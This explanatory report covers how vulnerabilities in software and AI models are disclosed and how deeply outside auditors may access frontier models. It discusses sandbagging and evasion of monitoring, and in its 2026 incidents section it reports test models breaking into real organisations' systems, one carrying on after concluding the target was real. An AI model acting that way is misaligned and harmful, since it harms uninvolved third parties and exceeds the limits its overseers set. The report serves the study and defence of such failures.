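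The dates fit either a leak or independent discovery. A leak of the first alert would have given attackers 13 days to build an exploit. But Microsoft sends alerts every month, so attackers who find a flaw on their own will sometimes start using it just after an alert. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a result, so the leak remains unconfirmed.

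Microsoft confirmed an earlier breach. In *MAPP Update*, a statement from May 2012, Microsoft's Yunsun Wee announced that the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech Technologies had broken its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft removed the company from the programme and tightened its controls.

Expulsion works less well when a partner's own government requires the disclosure. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted at least 19 Chinese companies among roughly 100 partners. Cary, a cybersecurity consultant whose research it cites, says China's Ministry of State Security can see any vulnerability companies report under Chinese rules. Twelve of the 19 also appear on a public list of "technical support units", which experts see as another way the authorities could get the information. This shows that the state had opportunities to learn about the SharePoint flaws, but not that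 any partner passed them on.

Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) quotes a Microsoft spokesman, David Cuddy, who said that the company had limited access in countries where participants must report vulnerabilities to their governments. China is one such country. The change took effect in July, and affected partners now get a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code.

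The programme had three tiers in May 2024, and the present list splits the lowest in two. A partner that gets five days' notice might have to report a vulnerability to its government well before a patch exists. If it gets six hours' notice, the patch will often be out before it has finished its report. Microsoft can therefore reduce the damage from a leak by shortening the notice, without proving who leaked or expelling anyone. In November 2026 Microsoft's public list of partners still included Alibaba, Baidu and several other Chinese companies. These companies' customers, who are also Microsoft's, now get protection later than the customers of partners in the five-day tier.

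### What AI vendors tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, has built a channel for competing AI vendors to warn one another about flaws. In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

All the members signed an agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that they may exchange three kinds of information:

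- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data;
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or tamper with a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

The list includes dangerous abilities as well as malfunctions, but the agreement covers only large risks to national security and public safety. A chatbot that gives poor medical advice would probably fall outside it. Sharing is also voluntary. A member that finds a jailbreak works on a competitor's model can report it lawfully and confidentially under the agreement, but is not required to.

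Companies outside the Forum include xAI, Mistral and the Chinese vendors that publish open-weight models. Businesses that build products on a member's model, independent researchers and the public are also left out. Some of these outsiders could act on a warning. For example, a hospital that uses a chatbot to answer patients could switch off a feature that attackers had learned to hijack.

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had helped them improve their systems. It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build leading models. It did not report how many flaws members had shared or how long repairs took after a warning, and it gave no example of a repair prompted by a warning, so outsiders have to rely on the members' claim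 that the agreement works. Google Project Zero and Anthropic publish such counts for software vulnerabilities without helping attackers, and the Forum could do the same.

Governments can also be recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes how a vendor might brief an agency on a new capability or on early results from its internal attack tests. Unlike the reports that some laws require, these briefings are voluntary and may be informal. The vendor and the agency agree on what is useful to share.

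### Flaws that AI finds in other people's software

AI vendors also know of flaws in software they don't own. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers vulnerabilities in open-source and commercial software that OpenAI's staff or AI agents find by examining code, or that the company comes across while using a product.

A security engineer reviews each report before it goes out. OpenAI then usually writes privately to the vendor or to the volunteers who maintain the code, and avoids public bug trackers. It also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, which is sensible but means it can protect itself while other users are still waiting.

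OpenAI sets no fixed deadline and normally publishes only with the vendor's consent. This is closer to the older form of coordinated disclosure than to Project Zero's 90 days. The policy allows publication without consent in several cases, including when:

- attackers are already exploiting the flaw;
- OpenAI cannot reach the vendor, or thinks that the vendor won't act;
- publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest;
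- the law requires it.

OpenAI may also notify a coordinator such as CERT/CC, or a government body such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, without the vendor's agreement. These exceptions give it considerable leverage over a slow vendor. But because OpenAI alone decides when they apply, a vendor cannot predict the publication date and users cannot hold OpenAI to one. The policy says that OpenAI may depart from it and that nobody should rely on it.

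Anthropic went further in April 2026 by restricting access to the model that was finding the vulnerabilities. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release, so it gave the model to a small group under a programme called Project Glasswing. TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

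When Anthropic found a flaw in somebody else's software, its disclosure policy required it to notify the maintainer privately and delay publishing the details so that users had time to install a patch. Partners could also run the model on their own software, which made them both finder and vendor. A partner in that position can repair a flaw without telling anyone, and no outside finder is waiting to publish it.

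Anthropic published a few examples and overall statistics from the partners' work, and promised much more detail once patches were widely deployed. That could take a long time, because most of the reported findings on its open-source dashboard still had no known patch in November 2026. Anthropic also warned that the vulnerabilities made public so far lag behind what its models can do, so anyone who judges the danger from published cases will underestimate it.

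Both companies' policies concern flaws that AI finds in other software. Neither obliges the company to tell anyone about a flaw in its own model. Some of the same practices suit jailbreaks. A finder should check a jailbreak before reporting it and should first tell whoever can reduce the harm. Waiting until patches are widely deployed works poorly for jailbreaks, because many have no complete patch.

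OpenAI also has less incentive to announce flaws in its own models, which embarrass it, than flaws in another company's product, which it loses little by announcing. If publication required the vendor's consent, OpenAI would decide whether flaws in its own models could be published. Outsiders who find those flaws could reasonably ask for the exceptions that OpenAI claims for itself, such as freedom to publish when the vendor won't act. The secrecy terms of OpenAI's 2025 bio bug bounty restricted publication instead.

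### How large should the circle be?

If each recipient of a warning has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − 0.99^n. For a single warning, that is 9.6% with ten recipients, 39.5% with fifty, and 63.4% with a hundred, roughly the size of Microsoft's programme in 2025. If Microsoft sent ten companies a warning every month on the same assumptions, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 70%.

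This makes small circles look better than they are, because it counts leaks but not the attacks that early warnings prevent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that warning ten companies prevents 400 break-ins, warning fifty prevents 1,000, and a leak causes 2,000. Leaks would then cause an expected 191 break-ins for the small circle and 790 for the large one, so each would prevent about 210 on balance. If a leak caused only 1,000 break-ins, the large circle would prevent about twice as many on balance as the small one. If a leak caused 4,000, the large circle would cause more break-ins than it prevented, and the small one would prevent roughly as many as it caused.

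Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 49 of 50 recipients each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the other has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 33%. Dropping the risky recipient lowers it to 4.8%. Choosing recipients well can therefore matter more than limiting their number, if the vendor can tell who is risky. The risks are not always independent, however. If one government can read the vulnerability reports of 19 partners, expelling one partner changes little. This is a reason to base access on partners' legal obligations, as Microsoft now does.

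The sum omits the harm to people who aren't warned. They get no early protection, but they face the same attackers if someone who was told about the flaw leaks it. Secrecy can also fail because someone else finds the flaw independently, as happened with the Linux flaw Dirty Frag. The more likely such rediscovery is, the less a vendor gains by warning only a few people, and the stronger the case for warning more defenders quickly.

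### Open methods, secret details

The holder of a finding can also divide it and give different parts to different people. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a government body, recommends this in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a July 2026 guide on the website of Canada's industry department, ISED. The guide asks evaluators to be open by default and to make exceptions only for particular dangerous or fragile details.

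An evaluator should publish the test's purpose and method, the model's exact version and settings, the result's limits, and any conflict of interest. The guide also calls for a confidence interval in almost every evaluation, which is a range that shows how much the result might change with a different set of similar questions. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may not be better.

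The guide proposes withholding test questions that contain dangerous information, attack methods that would help someone misuse a model, and a large share of any reusable test set. Vendors may train later models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then reveals little about how a model handles new questions. The guide would therefore keep much of a reusable test set private even if its questions were of no use to attackers.

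How much to reveal depends on the audience. The public gets enough detail to understand and judge the result, governments and other trusted bodies can receive more sensitive material under controls, and the vendor may need the full details to repair the flaw. An evaluator who discovers a jailbreak could publish its success rate, the model version and the number of attempts, but send the prompts only to the vendor and a government institute. If a dataset must stay secret, the evaluator can still explain how it was made and checked, and perhaps offer harmless sample questions.

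Readers of such a report would know that a safeguard failed and how badly, which is most of what a customer needs. They couldn't repeat the test, so they would have to trust the evaluator or find a second one with access to the withheld material. Selective disclosure also does little when the result itself is dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* starts from the opposite presumption. It also divides information among the public, trusted experts and a private tier, but it allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that sharing won't create a hazard. The two approaches may lead to the same decision about a recipe for a pathogen, which nobody should publish, but they differ on doubtful cases, such as the rate at which a model's biological safeguards fail. An evaluator following the Canadian guide would publish that rate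 unless there was a reason not to, while one following the Forum's tiers would first need to be confident that publishing was safe. A vendor that dislikes a result can nearly always raise some doubt, so the Canadian default seems better for summary results, though the Forum's seems better for working methods.

Government AI safety institutes must also decide what to share with each other. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the British and American institutes should give their foreign counterparts some categories of information, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Both institutes are in countries with leading AI vendors, so they may hold findings that their counterparts cannot easily get elsewhere.

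### Who chooses the circle

Vendors decide who belongs to most of these groups, and critics can fairly object that this lets them give out a public safety benefit as a private favour. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* says that its conditions are objective and measurable and that enrolment is open, but it also leaves membership decisions to Microsoft's "sole discretion". Partners may advertise their membership, and their products can block attacks earlier than a rejected competitor's. Microsoft is also choosing among its own competitors, because it sells security products too.

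The same objection applies to restricted models. In July 2026 the chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues that defenders need access to capable open models. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* reports the group's warning that blanket limits on such models could concentrate power in a few closed providers. The main example is Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When OpenAI's agents attacked it, closed commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack, so it used an open-weight model.

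Nvidia benefits commercially when more organisations run their own models, and it was one of the chosen partners in Project Glasswing. The Hugging Face case still shows that an outsider can urgently need a tool that a vendor has restricted. It is weaker evidence that outsiders need a vendor's findings, since a defender can't learn from an open model which flaws the vendor already knows about.

A vendor adds to the suspicion when it won't explain why it gave one company advance warning and refused it to another. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar argument about the US government's confidential evaluations of AI models: people who cannot see why a model was approved may put the decision down to political favour.

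Defenders of letting vendors choose the recipients reply that a fairer process would take too long. Anthropic argued in its April announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. If attackers will have similar tools within months, a neutral committee that takes six months to choose recipients could use up the whole head start. A vendor can choose in a week, and it knows better than most who maintains important software.

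This reply is strongest when the recipients can repair the flaw for everyone. If Apple or the Linux Foundation gets early access and ships a patch, people without early access benefit too. The reply is weaker for a programme like Microsoft's, where a security company protects its own customers while other companies' customers must wait for the patch.

Urgency can also justify choosing the first recipients quickly, but not making that choice permanent. A vendor could start with the recipients it knows, then within a few months publish its criteria, let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company, and set a date for wider release. Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry, but it made the fuller details depend on the spread of patches and gave no date.

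## How deep an auditor's access should go, and what it puts at risk

An auditor looks for flaws that the vendor may have missed or kept to itself, so the vendor has to decide how much of its model and records the auditor may see. Wider access supports firmer conclusions, but it also gives outsiders more to leak, copy or break. Several proposals from 2026 divide access into grades, which gives vendors and auditors common terms for discussing it.

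The proposals build on an argument from 2024. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, wrote that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models had worked mainly from the models' outputs. They gave several reasons why this is too little:

- A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and rare failures escape them.
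- An auditor who sees only outputs cannot examine the parts of a system separately. When a chatbot refuses a request, either the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. If it was the filter, the danger returns whenever the filter fails.
- A vendor that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without repairing the underlying flaw.

*Grey-box access* falls between black-box and white-box access and reveals some of a model's inner workings. Casper and colleagues add *outside-the-box access*, meaning access to the vendor's code, training data, documents and internal test results. They also describe *de facto white-box access*, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through the vendor's computers but cannot copy its weights. They say this otherwise allows every technique that full white-box access does.

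*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. Outputs are what users receive, an auditor can collect them without knowing how the model works, and collecting them avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers are compatible, because studying a model's internal states doesn't show how the finished product treats its users, and a thousand ordinary conversations may never include the input that makes it fail.

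### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide what a vendor grants into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it. They think these levels correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

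| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including to versions without safety training or with filters switched off; the model's written reasoning | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, how the safety filters work, the vendor's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Basic assurance that there are no obvious dangers |
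| AL2 | The probability the model gave each word; further training on the evaluator's own data; the filters' responses | How the vendor ran its own tests; the settings of the released product | At least 20 business days | More reliable estimates of what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |
| AL3 | The model's internal states; training towards goals the evaluator sets; direct tests of the filters | Full internal test reports and transcripts, a detailed breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Probably the most accurate assessment, including of hidden abilities |

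Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon. At AL1 she questions a version without safety training, and it gives poor answers. She can read its written reasoning for hints but may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is *sandbagging* (performing worse on a test than it could).

At AL2 she can train the model further on related material. If it soon gives good answers, it probably had the ability already. She can also read the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. If it gives a particular one-word answer 0.5% of the time, she would need about 600 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but she can find it in the probabilities from a single run.

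At AL3, an auditor can examine the model's internal states for signs that it is holding back, and compare her results with the vendor's full transcripts. The evidence that examining internal states works comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the benefits of AL3 for closed models are an extrapolation.

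Existing practice often falls short of AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but seldom enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Extra documents don't help much if evaluators have no time to read them. During a longer evaluation, however, the vendor may keep changing the model, so the results may apply to a version that is never released.

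Auditors with the lowest level of access may also get very little information. When the evaluator METR tested one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance was better than nothing, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is clearly within reach of the leading vendors. Most of their evidence is that various vendors have granted parts of it on separate occasions. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how they worked. It is less clear whether any vendor has given one evaluator all of AL2 at once.

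### Why audit the company as well as the model?

Even complete access to one model leaves out most of the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the risk the company poses. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while a riskier model runs inside the company or at one large customer.
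- The model stays the same, but the vendor later gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.
- Each part is safe on its own, but the parts are dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps by itself.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that hold the model's weights are not, and a thief who steals the weights leaves the safeguards behind.

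Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes which decisions and on what evidence. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so if an auditor can account for how the company used its hardware, the company will find it hard to hide such a model.

One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusion. Its costs are rough estimates, and its dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon.

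| Level | Duration | What the auditor relies on | What could still escape | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and largely the company's word for the rest | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Direct evidence: repeated internal tests, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
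| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

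The levels differ mainly in how much honesty the auditor assumes. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor checks samples but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving her and the samples are typical. An AAL-4 audit should be reliable even if a company with ample resources is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues envision using it for purposes such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

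AAL-2 makes the largest difference to who learns about known flaws. At that level the auditor repeats some of the vendor's tests and reads the records of how the vendor decided to release the model. She can then notice if the vendor published only its good results, which an AAL-1 auditor probably wouldn't. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all leading AI systems, and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies.

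The levels on the two scales don't correspond exactly. AAL-1 includes the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL2. An evaluator who spent 25 days with AL3 access to a single model would still be far from AAL-3, which requires years of access to the whole company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit if auditing became standard. This is a reason for caution about the paper's cost estimates and dates, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong. The case for AAL-3 and AAL-4 also relies on experience in other industries, because nobody had carried out an AI audit at either level when the proposal appeared.

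### What a vendor's records add

Auditors want the vendor's logs as well as the model because testing alone can miss rare flaws. Suppose a flaw appears in one in 2,000 uses (0.05%). An outside evaluator who runs 1,000 independent tests has about a 61% chance (0.9995^1000) of never seeing it, and would need about 6,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The vendor's log of a million uses would contain about 500 cases, enough to estimate how often the flaw occurs and what sets it off.

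The calculation assumes that every use has the same chance of showing the flaw, that one use doesn't affect another, that the evaluator's tests resemble real use, and that she recognises the flaw when she sees it. It also assumes that the log records enough detail for somebody to recognise the flaw from it.

In practice, flaws tend to cluster. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice half the time when people write in a language that accounts for 0.1% of uses. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but an evaluator who tests only in English will never find the flaw, however many tests she runs. If she suspects that language and tests in it, she will find the flaw in minutes, and she could use the log to work out where to look.

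Skilled evaluators already concentrate on likely weak points, so the 61% figure overstates their chance of missing the flaw. If their choice of tests makes each test ten times as likely to expose it, that chance falls below 1% over 1,000 tests.

Logs have limits too. They don't exist before release, when an audit could still change the decision to release the model. They don't contain failures that no user has yet triggered, such as hidden behaviour a saboteur has built in, which white-box methods are more useful for finding. They also contain users' private conversations. To protect these, the auditor could write a search, have the vendor run it, and see only the counts and a few cases with personal details removed. She would then need some way to confirm that the vendor ran the search properly.

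Somebody also has to read the records. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which a model had attacked real organisations. An outsider who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 96% chance of missing all six, and would have needed to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic had every transcript but didn't discover the earliest case, which happened in April, until July.

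### Seven risks, and how access affects them

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has studied access from the security side. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts, including people from AI vendors, evaluators and governments. Google supported the project. They cover closed models and private evaluators, and leave out regulators and the police. They identify seven risks:

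- *Model theft*: somebody gets a working copy of the model, by taking its weights or by training another model on its answers.
- *Capability reconstruction*: somebody learns enough about how the vendor built the model to build a similar one.
- *Model manipulation*: somebody alters the model itself, which affects everyone who uses it afterwards.
- *Jailbreak or safety bypass*: somebody gets round the safeguards without altering the model.
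- *Accidental exposure*: sensitive information gets out by mistake.
- *Credential compromise*: an attacker obtains an evaluator's login.
- *Access persistence*: an evaluator's access stays open after the work has ended, and somebody exploits it.

They treat *weaponisation*, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. Their matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Some of the ratings are below, with a dash where the matrix marks a combination as not applicable.

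| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Model manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Its internals, to read | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Its internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Tools and network connections | – | – | Medium | – | High |
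| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

In this matrix, "high" means that the access is the main way to carry out the attack, which is why asking a model questions is rated higher for jailbreaks than reading its internals. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. A "high" for jailbreaks and a "high" for stolen weights can therefore describe very different losses, and adding up the ratings in a row would be a mistake.

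Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access carries some risk, that the power to change a model's internals carries the most, and that query access and evaluation results carry the least overall. They still rate the risk of accidental exposure as "high" for evaluation results, because a list of a model's known weaknesses is useful to an attacker.

The report acknowledges that "some of the threats are hypothetical" and that its ratings are only indicative. Its examples are real, but only one, the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, began with outsiders whom a vendor had approved to study a model. The others include a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, criminals who adapted an open model, and a suspicion that a competitor trained its own model on OpenAI's answers. The matrix is a good checklist of what could go wrong, but it provides little evidence of how often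 evaluators cause harm.

### Safeguards

For most of these risks, Hurel and colleagues suggest three kinds of safeguard.

*Technical* safeguards limit what an evaluator can do. A vendor can keep the weights in a *secure enclave*, a sealed area of a computer where approved programs can use data but nobody can copy it. The vendor can also prevent files from leaving the test environment, require a physical key to log in, and make accounts expire automatically.

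*Procedural* safeguards govern how people work. They include vetting evaluators, training them in security, reviewing logs of their sessions, and checking at the end that every account is closed.

*Contractual* safeguards are duties that both sides agree to. Evaluators may have to delete data after the work, report security breaches, and tell the vendor about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. These safeguards also include legal protection for good-faith research.

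The report makes vendors responsible for all the technical safeguards and both sides responsible for the contractual ones. This seems sensible, since an evaluator cannot secure someone else's computer. But the list of safeguards omits model manipulation, although the matrix rates the ability to alter a model as the most dangerous kind of access. The report also suggests deadlines for telling the vendor about a finding but none for telling the public, so an evaluator could accept every safeguard on the list and still have no right to publish.

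### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers. According to RUSI, which draws on a letter from two US senators, Meta did not restrict access to the underlying data, software and model. The complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it.

Meta was responsible for the terms of access, because it chose to let the model leave its own computers. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure, although a recipient may well have passed the model on deliberately. Either way, most of their other safeguards would have done little once the copies were out, because an expired login doesn't delete files that were already downloaded, and a promise to destroy data works only if the recipient keeps it.

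The leak is strong evidence against sending weights to outsiders, but much weaker evidence against letting them study the weights on the vendor's own machines. If Meta had offered the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe, researchers could have run the same analyses without receiving a copy they could leak.

### The test environments of 2026

In 2026, AI models being tested did harm outside the companies that built them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, either from an outside evaluator's test environment or while interacting with it (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

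*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. They were doing exercises in which a model has to break into simulated systems and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet.

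- Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised that the system was probably real, and carried on.
- Software that Mythos 5 made public ran on 15 real systems, and the model gained access to a security company's infrastructure.
- The research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

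The test environment involved Irregular, a cybersecurity evaluation company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with its partner. A note by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, says that, by Anthropic's account, neither company knew about the open connection. It adds that the instructions set no limits on where the models could look, and that the tests ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses on its released models.

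Irregular and Anthropic therefore shared responsibility. The fault was in an environment that Irregular helped provide, but Anthropic had given the models false information about it, removed their safeguards, and not confirmed that the machines were offline. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a reasonable way to plan them but doesn't settle who was at fault. The public account also comes mostly from Anthropic.

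The UK AI Security Institute reported a different problem on 4 August. It had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, with the models' cyber safeguards off, so it was responsible for that configuration. Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad* reports that the institute found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute found no resulting harm.

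### Why Anthropic stopped the tests

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, after its review turned up suspicious transcripts. It found all three incidents the next day, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it published. The other two had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped because its tests could harm third parties. None of the reports suggests that an evaluator had stolen or leaked anything.

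The pause covered outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Anthropic also stopped its internal ones, but only briefly, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. So for part of that summer, it seems only Anthropic was running such tests on its unreleased models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company lifted the external pause in its 31 August update, which also announced new rules for outside testers.

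Under those rules, evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards should keep their environments isolated, with no internet access by default. They should check the configuration before each test, state exactly which actions are allowed, and watch the model as it works.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their makers intend). By the end of August it blamed both, saying that the models had interpreted evidence to fit what they already believed and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later simulation, Anthropic found that two newer models misbehaved much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates it called concerning. So a vendor's first account of its own incident may be incomplete even when the vendor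 publishes it promptly, which supports Anthropic's plan to have METR review the incidents independently.

RUSI's framework, published two months before these disclosures, fits them poorly. Its seven risks mostly concern harm to the vendor, such as a stolen model or a leaked secret, whereas the victims here were bystanders. The report mentions misbehaviour by models but concentrates on what people do. For access to tools and network connections, its matrix marks both accidental exposure and weaponisation as not applicable, and none of its safeguards explicitly requires a check that a test environment is offline. The report describes the matrix as a living document, and requiring that check would be an obvious addition.

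The incidents also support the case for auditing organisations as well as models. An auditor who examined only Opus 4.7 could have learned that it would attack a system it thought was simulated, but not that the simulation was connected to the internet, because that fault lay in the arrangements between two companies.

### Does security justify narrow access?

Vendors have real reasons to limit what auditors see. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who can read a model's output probabilities may work out details of its design. An evaluator who works for several vendors could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Deep access also takes staff time, often just before a release, when the vendor has least to spare.

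But the failures of 2023 and 2026 had little to do with how closely outsiders could examine a model. Meta lost control of LLaMA because it handed over copies. The 2026 tests went wrong because models without safeguards could reach the internet, and running a model without safeguards requires only AL1 access. A vendor that refused every request for white-box access could still have had the same accidents.

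This evidence is limited because outsiders have rarely had deep access to closed models. The lack of known leaks from such audits may only mean that few have taken place. A vendor could fairly start with a few evaluators and widen access as they prove reliable.

The added risk also depends on how many people can already access the model. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 employees can access the weights and the vendor gives four auditors the same access. The expected number of leaks rises by 1% if the auditors are as trustworthy as the employees, or by 10% if each auditor is ten times as risky. A 10% increase might be worth worrying about, but supervising the auditors' access on the vendor's premises should reduce it.

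Other industries have long used such arrangements. When one company considers buying another, a separate team may study confidential documents in a *clean room*, and its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar rooms for AI auditors, or monitored laptops that the vendor issues. Outside investigators worked on site at OpenAI in summer 2026. Secure enclaves could one day allow similar access remotely. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such system, but so far only on small models not in commercial use.

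On-site access can also reduce the danger of letting an auditor alter a model. RUSI rates the risk of such changes so highly partly because they affect everyone who uses the model later. If the auditor alters a separate copy and the vendor deletes it afterwards, customers never encounter the changes. Someone could still steal the altered copy, so it needs at least as much protection as the original.

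It is harder to decide who may watch the auditor. Hurel and colleagues want the vendor to review evaluators' sessions and look for suspicious patterns in their questions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the vendor from observing or influencing the tests, since a vendor that sees the questions can prepare its next model for them. These proposals can't both be fully adopted. As a compromise, the vendor could receive automatic alarms about large data transfers, while a third party keeps the detailed record and opens it only if somebody suspects a breach.

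On-site access does little to contain information that is dangerous in itself, because an auditor can remember a working method for defeating a biological safeguard after leaving the building. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing hazardous details that aren't central to the results, or restricting the most sensitive reports to evaluators with strong security. The danger is a good reason to withhold particular pages, but not to withhold the number of times a safeguard failed or the minutes of the meeting where the vendor decided to release the model despite those failures.

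Narrow access also creates a security risk, because attackers may exploit flaws that auditors cannot find. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic writes that testing by the American and British government institutes "materially improved the security of our systems". The institutes had received several versions of the company's safety filters and details of how they worked. Anthropic's assessment is probably generous, since it was thanking its partners.

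Security is therefore a good reason to keep weights on the vendor's computers, cut test environments off from the internet, and close accounts on time. It is a much weaker reason to stop auditors from examining the model on those computers or reading the vendor's own test results in a locked room.

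## Two outside investigations at OpenAI in summer 2026

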